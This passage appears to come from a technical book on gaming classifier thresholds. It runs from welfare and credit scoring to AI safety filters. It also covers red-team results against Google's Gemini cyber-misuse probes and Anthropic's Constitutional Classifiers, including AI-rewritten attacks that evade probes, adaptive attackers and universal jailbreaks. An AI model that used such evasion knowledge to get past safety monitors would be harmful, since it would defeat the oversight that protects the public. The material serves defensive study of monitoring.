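A score can fall because someone has learned to look different or because the person has actually changed. In Colombia, an official who typed in false answers lowered a family's score without making the family poorer. In Kenya, people did change how they used their phones, but making more calls does not raise anyone's income. Both are gaming, because what the score was meant to detect stayed the same. A response is real change when it also alters what the score is meant to detect. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study and so learn the subject. Their model leaves such cases out, and they compare each payment with a characteristic measured beforehand, so any response to the reward counts as gaming.

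A welfare agency would not want families to become poor in order to qualify, but the operator of a safety classifier usually wants people to stop doing what the classifier detects. Suppose an app store flags 75 of 100 harmful apps and then publishes its criteria, and the developers of 30 flagged apps change them enough to score below the threshold. If the developers only disguised the apps, 55 harmful apps get through instead of 25. If they removed the harmful features, 25 still get through, and the total number of harmful apps falls to 70. Tightening the threshold makes sense in the first case, but in the second it would mostly punish developers who had removed the harmful features.

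The store's records would look the same whether the apps were disguised or really reformed, with 30 fewer flags and perhaps an excess of scores just below the threshold. The TPR falls in both cases, to 45% with disguise and 64% with reform. It falls with reform because the reformed apps were ones the classifier used to catch. To tell the cases apart, the store needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score. Camacho and Conover had household surveys for this purpose, and a store could have people inspect a random sample of apps just below the threshold.

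### Larger stakes and unknown attackers

The payments in Kenya rose smoothly with the score, so nobody had a cut-off to aim for. The estimated costs can still suggest how far people would go to reach one. If passing is worth B cents, changing a behaviour by d actions is worthwhile as long as (c/2) × d² is no more than B, so the furthest anyone will move is

d = √(2B/c)

For a $10 prize, that is about 239 extra texts or 65 extra calls in a week, but only a third of a second of average evening call length. A $1,000 prize would make each change ten times as large. These figures extrapolate well beyond the payments used to fit the model, but they show why a threshold that works at low stakes may fail when the same score is used to decide something valuable.

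Other operators can use the basic method of finding out which features are easy to change and reducing their weight before releasing the rule, but they will have more trouble getting the measurements. Björkegren and colleagues had a known group of volunteers who agreed to be watched for weeks, including weeks with no reward for changing, and could pay them to alter one behaviour at a time. People who intend harm are unlikely to enrol in such a study, and, as with spam, the measurements may leave out the easiest disguise.

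The average difficulty of gaming a rule can also obscure how much one person or office can do. In Colombia, one office could lower thousands of scores, and the families who benefited did not need to know the formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day.

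## Credit scoring: recalibrating after applicants respond

A lender can rarely run an experiment like the one in Kenya before each change to its scoring rule. Instead, lenders usually refit the rule now and then on recent applicants, many of whom were already responding to the previous version. In the small example from the last section, repeated refitting settled on a weight of 0.68, although 0.59 would have given a lower error. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) work out when repeated refitting settles on a stable rule and how far that rule can be from the best one.

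A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if forecasting that a candidate will get 0% of the vote leads to a share above 0%, and forecasting 100% leads to a share below 100%, some forecast in between must match its own result. The argument fails if the outcome can jump, as it can when a threshold is used.

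### Stable rules and optimal rules

Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ (a set of weights, or just a threshold) with the smallest average loss on one fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that appears once people have responded to θ. The performative risk of a rule is its loss on the cases it brings about:

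PR(θ) = average loss of θ on cases from D(θ)

A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. A rule is performatively stable if no other rule would do better on the data that the stable rule produces. In the last section's example, 0.59 is optimal and 0.68 is stable.

An operator can check whether a rule is stable by refitting on current data and seeing whether the rule changes. It is much harder to check whether a rule is optimal, meaning the one a Stackelberg leader would choose, because current data don't show how people would respond to a different rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable rules to echo chambers, since the data contain no evidence against them even if a better rule exists.

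Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can recast as a lending example. Half the applicants look risky and half look safe. The lender predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the risky half and 50% − θ for the safe half, and sets interest rates to match. The true default rates are 70% + 0.2θ and 30% − 0.2θ respectively, because higher interest causes some defaults and lower interest prevents others.

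| Rule | θ | Predicted default rate, risky half | Actual rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 20% | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 25% | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 33% | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable rule predicts both default rates correctly, but the optimal rule has lower squared error even though it gets them wrong. It pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, which fits the rule to people as they currently are.

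Deterrence is a form of steering, even though steering seems sinister when a lender overcharges people until they default. The arms inspector's threshold of just under 3.84 was a good choice because it kept the inspectee from committing violations. But it wasn't stable, because refitting after a year without violations would have raised the threshold and removed the deterrent.

### Refitting again and again

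Suppose the best threshold for this month's applicants is always 1 plus e times last month's threshold. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show where refitting breaks down. If e is positive, applicants partly follow the threshold, for instance by inflating their scores when it rises. If e is negative, a high threshold leads to a low one the next month. The same alternation occurred in the last section's example, where a heavy weight caused more gaming and the next refit therefore produced a lighter weight, so the weights ran 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and so on.

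| Round | Threshold if e = 0.5 | Threshold if e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.88 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.97 | −0.90 |

With e = 0.5, the threshold settles at 2, and its distance from 2 halves every round. With e = −1.2, there is also a stable threshold, at 0.45, but each refit overshoots it by 20% more than the last. With e = 1, the threshold rises by 1 every round, so no stable value exists.

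An operator could reduce the swings by moving only halfway to each newly fitted threshold. With e = −1.2, the threshold would go from 1 to 0.4, then 0.46, then 0.454, and stay there. Smaller steps don't help if e is 1 or more, because applicants then move the target at least as fast as the operator approaches it.

The main theorem extends this to rules with many parameters. Refitting converges to a single stable rule if

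ε × β / γ < 1

where ε is the sensitivity of the data, β the smoothness of the loss and γ its convexity. Sensitivity limits how far the data move when the rule moves: changing the parameters by a distance of 1 may shift the cases by an average distance of at most ε. Smoothness limits how much a given shift in the data can tilt the loss. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so a large γ keeps a tilt from moving the minimum very far. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. In the one-parameter example β equals γ, so the theorem requires e to lie between −1 and 1.

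Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail if any of these conditions is missing. If the loss is linear, for example, its minimum is at one end of the permitted range, and even a weak response from applicants can reverse the slope, making successive refits alternate between the two ends. They also prove that stable and optimal rules lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. A stable rule is therefore a reasonable substitute for the optimal one when people respond only weakly.

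They then simulated a lender, using records of 18,357 borrowers from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of ten features: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. Applicants moved each feature in proportion to its weight in the lender's logistic regression model. Refitting settled within a few rounds when the response was weak but diverged when it was strong.

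The theorem's condition seems stricter than necessary. Only the weakest response strength in the simulation, ε = 0.01, met it. A version of refitting that took one small step per round also settled when the response was weak, although none of the strengths tested met the condition for that version.

The simulated applicants all shifted by the same amount, even when the shift could not change the lender's decision. A lender could cancel out such a shift by moving the threshold. The simulation is therefore a fair test of whether refitting eventually stops changing the model, but it is a poor measure of how much accuracy a lender permanently loses.

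### Applicants who aim for the cut-off

Real applicants may care only about passing the threshold. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study applicants who know the threshold exactly and do just enough to pass it. Each either moves up to the threshold or doesn't move at all, so scores pile up there and leave a gap just below. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that there may then be no stable rule if even some applicants don't respond.

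In the bell-curve example, suppose that attackers can lower a score by up to 1, but lower it only as far as they need to, while harmless scores stay the same. As before, 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful and a miss counts 8.3 times as much as a false alarm. Each time the attackers respond, the operator refits the threshold to the nearest 0.1.

| Threshold | Loss the refit predicts | Loss after attackers respond |
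|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 307 | 619 |
| 2.2 | 313 | 618 |
| 2.1 | 330 | 625 |
| 2.0 | 357 | 640 |
| 1.9 | 397 | 666 |
| 2.9 | 400 | 696 |
| 2.3 | 307 | 619 |

Attackers cluster just below each threshold and move down when it is lowered. Each refit lowers it by another 0.1 because that appears to catch them all with few extra false alarms. At 1.9, the extra false alarms from lowering it again outweigh the apparent gain, so the refit raises the threshold to 2.9, on the far side of the gap the attackers have left. The next refit lowers it to 2.3, and the cycle repeats.

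The optimal threshold is about 2.24, with a loss of 618, but an operator who started there would refit and move to a different threshold. The resulting cycle raises the average loss only about 4% above that minimum. The forecasts are a bigger problem, because the loss predicted at each refit is just 50% to 60% of the loss that follows.

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003 as evidence that people may not hit a threshold so precisely. The number of people didn't jump at 620, then a common cut-off for the best loans, though lenders also looked at other things and didn't all use the same cut-off. In New York's high school exit exams, the number of scores did jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust them during grading, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms. Similarly, Colombia's poverty scores began to pile up at the cut-off when officials knew the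 formula and controlled the answers.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative model in which everyone responds perfectly to a slightly mistaken idea of the rule. The mistakes spread out the pile-up, so stable rules exist again. Ordinary applicants probably behave this way, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can check the score before submitting anything, so they make no such mistakes.

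### Ordinary risk control

Refitting aims for a low average loss, but many operators would rather have a guarantee that one kind of error stays below a set limit. Risk control provides this guarantee by choosing the threshold on a labelled calibration set, with a margin for sampling error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to language model output. A second model rates how safe the output looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below the threshold.

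Suppose an operator wants false alarms on at most 5% of safe conversations and has 999 safe ones for calibration. The basic method picks the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 49 of them, since (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A stricter version that keeps the rate within 5% for, say, 90% of possible calibration sets would allow only about 37 flags.

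In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, this monitor kept false alarms within the limit. It also raised correct alarms earlier than more elaborate methods did, and in mathematics it raised them after about half of the solution. It caught almost everything with a rating model trained on the same kind of data, but less than 80% with a general-purpose one on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) already treats this kind of calibrated monitoring as established practice.

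The guarantee requires future cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Schirmer and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the weaknesses their monitor inherits from the rating model. The hostile conversations in their tests came from an older collection, so the people in them were trying to get past a language model, not this monitor.

The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms. When attackers disguise their cases, a limit on false alarms still holds, as in the first section, but a limit on misses can fail.

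### Relaxing the threshold in steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, try to maintain such a limit while people respond to every new threshold. In their credit example, a model predicts each applicant's risk of default. Applicants at or below the threshold get a loan automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The limit applies to the share of all applicants who get an automatic loan and then default.

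The lender starts with the safest threshold, which sends everyone to a reviewer, and relaxes it in rounds. In each round it collects n cases under the current threshold and then picks the highest new threshold for which

measured risk + confidence width + guard × increase in threshold ≤ limit

The measured risk is the share of collected cases that defaulted and that the new threshold would have approved. The confidence width accounts for sampling error and the number of rounds. The guard, τ, accounts for how applicants respond to the new threshold. The lender stops once the increase is smaller than a preset minimum.

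The key assumption is that when the threshold moves by x, the resulting change in the data changes the risk by at most γ × x. If the guard is at least γ, the third term is large enough to cover this change. Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, every threshold along the way then keeps the risk within the limit. The risk at the last threshold is also within a set distance of the limit, so that threshold isn't needlessly strict.

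An invented example clarifies the guard's role. Half of all applicants would default, and their predicted risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anyone who can pass by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 does so. The limit is 0.30, the confidence width is 0.035 and the current threshold is 0.10. Everyone who started at 0.40 or less has dropped to 0.10 or below, so the measured risk is 0.20 and nobody is left between 0.10 and 0.40. To a lender with no guard, raising the threshold into that gap would seem to add no risk.

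| Guard | Next threshold | Risk after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The true sensitivity here is 0.5, and both smaller guards break the limit. A guard of 1 is safe but slow, since each round covers only half of the remaining distance to 0.23. The procedure never tightens the threshold, so a lender who guessed too low and overshot would find no room to relax it further and would stop there, keeping a threshold that breaks the limit.

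Li and colleagues tested the procedure on the same public credit data, with roughly equal numbers of defaulters and other borrowers. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough to pass, and the lender collected 2,000 cases per round. A run failed if its final risk was above the limit of 0.3 or more than 0.082 below it, and Li and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 10%. They calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38 by multiplying the share of defaulters (0.432) by the highest density of defaulters' predicted risks (3.20).

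| Guard | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | More than 10% of runs failed |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | Final risk stayed within the limit |
| 1 | Almost no runs failed |
| 2 | Almost no runs failed, but the threshold moved in smaller steps over more rounds |

Guards well below 1.38 were enough, because 1.38 is the worst-case sensitivity and the real sensitivity was probably between 0.2 and 0.5. Li and colleagues could calculate the worst case because they had defined how applicants respond. A real lender would have to guess that response from experience, or measure it as Björkegren and colleagues did.

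The limit is also looser than it sounds. About 43% of the applicants in the test were defaulters, so a risk of 0.3 means giving automatic loans to around 69% of those defaulters. In the full dataset only 6.4% default, so approving everybody would satisfy a limit of 0.3 on the average loss. For this case, Li and colleagues limit the average loss among the worst 10% of cases. This required 10,000 cases per round and a guard of at least 2.05, ten times the sensitivity, because averaging over a tenth of the cases can magnify any change tenfold. Serious misuse of a chatbot is likely to be far rarer than default, so it would require even more cases.

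Lenders also lack some of the labels they need to measure the risk of a more lenient threshold, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have defaulted. A safety team is better off at the start, when reviewers see every case and can label it. As the threshold relaxes, the team has to keep sending a random sample of unflagged cases to reviewers, or it won't know what it is missing.

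The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. If attackers have pushed the ROC curve down, the lender can meet a limit on misses only by flagging more harmless cases. Li and colleagues concede that the procedure may sometimes find no better threshold than the safest one, which flags everyone.

### One attacker with many accounts

Small changes in the threshold cause small shifts in the data when many people decide independently. Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.21 gives a reason to change their behavior only to the few applicants who can just reach 0.21.

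Applicants who stop exactly at the cut-off formally violate the assumption, because a tiny change in the threshold then moves all of them from one side of a given score to the other. This may not matter in practice, because the lender approves the same people whether they stop at the threshold or go well past it, and the risk still rises gradually if the lender only ever relaxes the threshold.

A single party that controls many cases is more dangerous. Suppose a fraud ring can lower the predicted risk of its forged applications to 0.25 and waits to apply until the threshold reaches that level. Among individual applicants, honest and dishonest, the risk at that threshold is 0.26. When the lender moves the threshold from 0.24 to 0.25, a guard of 1.38 allows for an increase in risk of about 0.014. The ring then submits 200 of the next 2,000 applications. All 200 pass and default, which raises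 the risk to about 0.33.

A guard of 7.4 would have covered that jump. If the lender had moved by 0.001 instead of 0.01, it would have needed a guard of 74, because the ring's response is the same size however small the step is. So no finite guard is enough for every step. More data wouldn't help either, since the ring doesn't appear in the data until it applies. The arms inspectee is the extreme case, a single party that switches from never violating to always violating as the threshold passes 3.84.

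The lender can at least notice the jump in the next round and, if the procedure is changed to allow it, return to the previous threshold, but the ring will already have its money.

### How long to wait between updates

Under the distribution map, a given rule always produces the same data, however recently the operator introduced it. In reality, people take time to respond, so an operator who measures too early sees responses to the previous rule.

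Even a correct guard can fail if the lender recalibrates before applicants respond. In the invented example, a guard of 0.5 raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.23. If the lender collects its next batch before applicants hear about the change, the data still have the empty stretch up to 0.40 and the measured risk is still 0.20. The formula then permits another increase of 0.13, to 0.36, and the risk is 0.33 once applicants adapt. Waiting is slow in lending because a bad loan can take months or years to default.

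Zrnic and colleagues argue that the slower side leads, and they treat the pace of updating as something the operator can choose. An operator that chooses to lead can search for the optimal rule by trying small random changes, leaving each in place until people have responded, and moving towards those with lower losses. In the bell-curve example, an operator who held thresholds of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 long enough would record losses of about 640, 618 and 625 and stay near 2.2, without needing a theory of what attackers want. The drawback is that the search can take many trials. In the general guarantee, the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trials, so halving that loss takes 16 times as many.

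If an operator instead adjusts in response to people's behavior, people can plan around its adjustments. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the platform's pricing algorithm would detect a shortage, then logged back on to collect the higher fares.

A lender can still do better by following, as one of their linear-regression models shows. In the model, the lender predicts an outcome from a single feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 and would predict the outcome perfectly if nobody changed it. Applicants can raise the feature by up to 2. If the lender leads, they raise it by the full 2, and the lender's best weight on the feature is only 0.2. The lender's mean squared error is then 0.8, and applicants gain 0.4 in their predicted outcome. If the applicants lead, they raise the feature by just 1, because they know that if they raised it further,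 the lender would lower the weight so much that they would gain less. The weight is then 0.5, the lender's error falls to 0.5 and the applicants' gain rises to 0.5.

Both sides do better, but I would not expect ordinary applicants to behave like this. The model treats them as a group with one shared plan, whereas each real applicant has almost no effect on the lender's weights and so has no reason to hold back. (The model also overstates the harm from gaming, because its lender can't subtract the average rise from everyone's score.) Drivers managed to act as a group by coordinating. An attacker who sends most of the harmful traffic to a filter wouldn't need to coordinate, and could save a working disguise until using it was worth losing it to the next update.

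## Google's cyber-misuse probes: a threshold chosen on held-out data

A company that offers a language model to the public has to screen requests from many ordinary users as well as from attackers like these. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a classifier that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google drew on their findings for the filters it now runs on public versions of Gemini. The team fit the threshold to labelled data in the usual way, then tested it on several kinds of prompt they had not used to fit it.

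### What the probe reads

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to classify the prompt with a second language model. Kramár and colleagues took activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained their probes on about 3,200 labelled examples.

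Cyber misuse is hard for any classifier to detect because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from an industry body, lists faster discovery and patching of vulnerabilities among the benefits of AI, and warns that the same abilities could help malicious actors. A programmer asking for a security review of some code may use much the same words as someone looking for a way to break in. Both kinds of request also resemble everyday coding requests, which are far more common.

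Long prompts cause a different problem. Programmers may paste in whole code repositories, and some of the test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. A probe has to turn a score for each token into one score for the prompt. If it takes the average, a short harmful request in a large amount of code hardly changes the result, and a simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. If it takes the highest score, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. With a one-in-a-million chance per token, a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. One probe of this type flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones.

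The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It works on long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which are labelled prompts kept out of training. The weights are 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions and 5 for each miss rate.

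Only two kinds of prompt were in the validation data, however: short ordinary requests and short attack requests. The weight of 2 therefore had no influence on the threshold, and the rule amounts to minimising

50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate

This is the cost-minimising rule with K = 10. In the bell-curve example, it would put the threshold at 2.27, giving an FPR of 1.2% and a TPR of 77%.

The weights apply to rates, so if one request in 10,000 is an attack, a K of 10 makes one missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm.

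Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew the test data from different distributions than the validation data. The ordinary requests in the validation data are unrelated to coding, whereas those in the test data are all about coding. The test data also include long prompts, conversations, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by an AI model, none of which was used to choose the threshold. If both sets had come from the same source, the test would have shown only that the threshold works on data similar to the data used to choose it.

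They also disclose that they changed the weights once. Misses originally had a weight of 1, which led to few false alarms but many misses. The next table compares the selected probe type under both weightings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
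| Short coding requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 1.6% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short, undisguised requests | 16.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 10.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 39.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 7.7% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
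| Requests rewritten by an AI model | 69.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Suppose a million short coding requests include 100 undisguised attacks. Changing the weight from 1 to 5 would catch about 8 more of them and add about 4,900 false alarms. If an AI model had rewritten all 100 attacks, the same change would catch 27 more of them and add the same number of false alarms.

Some of these rates are imprecise. Every rate reported for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 such conversations. The true FPR behind the reported 11.5% could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

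Whether the probe or Flash is better overall depends on the weights. Flash gives a yes or no answer with no threshold to adjust, so its error rates are the same under both. With misses weighted 1, the probe has a weighted test error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. With misses weighted 5, Flash is ahead, at 2.04% to the probe's 2.64%. (Applying the final weights to the printed error rates gives higher totals, about 3.1% and 4.2%, but in the same order.)

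### Two thresholds and a second opinion

An operator can also combine the two classifiers in a cascade, which researchers at Anthropic had already tried. The cascade clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold and sends the rest to a language model, which makes the final decision.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by first sending every validation prompt to the language model, Flash. They then reassign prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. At the setting with the lowest error, the cascade defers 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main chart, or about 3% according to its appendix. If those prompts are of average length, this costs about 8% or 3% as much as running Flash on everything. Another setting has a lower error than Flash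 alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

It may seem odd that adding a cheap classifier could improve on the expensive one at all. The bell curves show how it can happen. Take a score that is r times as common among attacks as among harmless prompts. Using the weights above, clearing such prompts has a relative loss of 5r and flagging them a loss of 50. If Flash's error rates are 0.3% and 8.6% whatever the probe's score, deferring has a loss of

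50 × 0.003 + 5r × 0.086 = 0.15 + 0.43r

Clearing is best when r is below about 0.033 and flagging when it is above about 116, so the thresholds are 0.36 and 3.08. In the last column of the next table, attackers have found a disguise that lowers the probe's scores by 1 but does not affect Flash.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
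| Probe alone | 1.2% | 23% | 61% |
| Flash alone | 0.3% | 9% | 9% |
| Cascade | 0.2% | 5% | 12% |

The cascade does better than Flash on the original attacks because the probe is almost always right about extreme scores, where Flash would make its usual mistakes. The cascade defers 36% of harmless prompts here, since the bell curves overlap more than the real probe's scores seem to. Once attackers adapt to the probe, the cascade still does far better than the probe alone but falls behind Flash, because about 5% of the disguised attacks score below 0.36 and never reach Flash. A disguise that works on the probe may well work on Flash too. If Flash missed 21% of the disguised attacks, as it did with the rewritten requests in Google's test, the cascade would miss 22%.

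Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds to random ones like the app store's, partly because someone whose prompt is refused, unlike a banned developer, can often resubmit it until a random threshold lets it through. They also prove that achieving the lowest error never requires randomness, although meeting a particular cost budget might.

### Old disguises and new ones

The probe missed known jailbreaks less often than undisguised requests. People developed those jailbreaks to fool language models, not this probe, and the way they alter a prompt may make it look more suspicious. A low miss rate on a published collection of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the probe would catch attackers who adapt to it.

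The rewritten requests are closer to what an adapting user would send. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each harmful request, the probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. If scores were normally distributed, that rise would correspond to a drop of about 1.2 standard deviations in the average score, slightly more than the drop of 1 assumed in the bell-curve example. But each prompt was a single attempt, written without feedback on whether earlier ones had worked.

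Kramár and colleagues had first built a more adaptive attacker, a language model that got up to ten attempts at each request and learned after each one whether the attempt had passed the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests. It did worse than the same number of independent first attempts would have. That is weak evidence that the probe resists adaptation, because the attacking model may have been bad at using the feedback, and a human expert or a newer model might learn more from it.

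An automated search for better instructions then raised the attacker's success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed the monitor and got an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training, so a rewrite that made the request harmless did not count. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, but a persistent attacker can still succeed far more often than the miss rate per prompt suggests.

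Kramár and colleagues similarly write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work by Milad Nasr and others to support the view that doing so is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

### Why Google uses the probes anyway

Google justifies deploying the probes largely by comparing them with the alternatives. Safety training alone doesn't reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, and having an equally capable language model check every request could double the cost of the service. A probe gives much of the same protection at almost no extra cost. Google presents the probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures that target users rather than single prompts.

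Such measures can partly offset the probe's weakness against repeated attempts. Suppose Google closed an account after a single flag. At the FPR for short coding requests, an honest programmer would have a 50% chance of losing the account within 100 requests. If Google waited for five flags, that chance would fall below 0.1%, assuming false alarms were independent. An attacker sending rewritten requests would get an average of about four past the probe before the fifth flag. But an honest security researcher who asked 100 security questions would have about an 80% chance of reaching five flags.

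Google's later models combine several defences. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash has enhanced safeguards against offensive cyber misuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers account enforcement, access for trusted users and safeguards that act while the model is running. It assesses adversarial robustness separately from coverage.

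Trusted access could help the security researcher in the example. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the Fairwind Program gives selected defenders the model without its usual guardrails. If enough defenders moved to such a scheme, fewer of the harmless prompts left for the filter would look like attacks, and Google could lower the threshold with fewer false alarms than the same change would cause now. Defenders without access would have more of their harmless prompts flagged at the lower threshold, and attackers would have a reason to try to pass the vetting.

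## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: fixed thresholds against human red-teamers

The attackers in Google's tests were AI models with a few attempts each. Anthropic has paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking its filters and has published results for several versions. During each round, the attackers learn while the filter's threshold stays fixed, so the results come close to measuring how well a fixed threshold works once people adapt to it.

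### The first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which two fine-tuned language models screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the guarded model's answer as it is generated, updating the score with every token, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Both were trained on synthetic conversations that another model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and block (such as purifying restricted chemicals).

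Anthropic's main worry is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. A novice who wanted to make a weapon would need good answers at many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the success rate of their best red-teamer. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at one step doesn't predict success at the next. With a universal jailbreak it does, so the need for many good answers no longer provides this protection.

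Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 of them took an active part. Participants tried to get the guarded model to answer ten questions, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points on a checklist of key information as an unguarded model's typical answer. A universal jailbreak had to produce answers that counted for all ten questions.

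None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, though nine described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six questions. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, none got more than five. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer, and no choice of threshold protects against such an error.

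The filter in this test refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be deployed. For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. Following the Neyman-Pearson criterion, they kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in a prepared collection while staying under caps on the false-positive rate for several sets of harmless prompts. The new version added 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and cut the success rate of held-out jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

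The two best-known results therefore come from different filters. Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the filter that refused 44% of traffic, but the filter with very few refusals was tested on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak a guarded model for a week in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

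### Four filters with similar false-alarm budgets

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four later systems, all of which people attacked under a similar bounty. The first, called "last-generation", still has separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers had learned to exploit the fact that each classifier saw only half of the exchange, so the second system uses one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The third screens everything with a small classifier and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The fourth, which the researchers call production-grade, works much like Google's cascade. A probe screens everything and passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores for that traffic.

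An attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The next table gives each system's cost relative to the previous generation's.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
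| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
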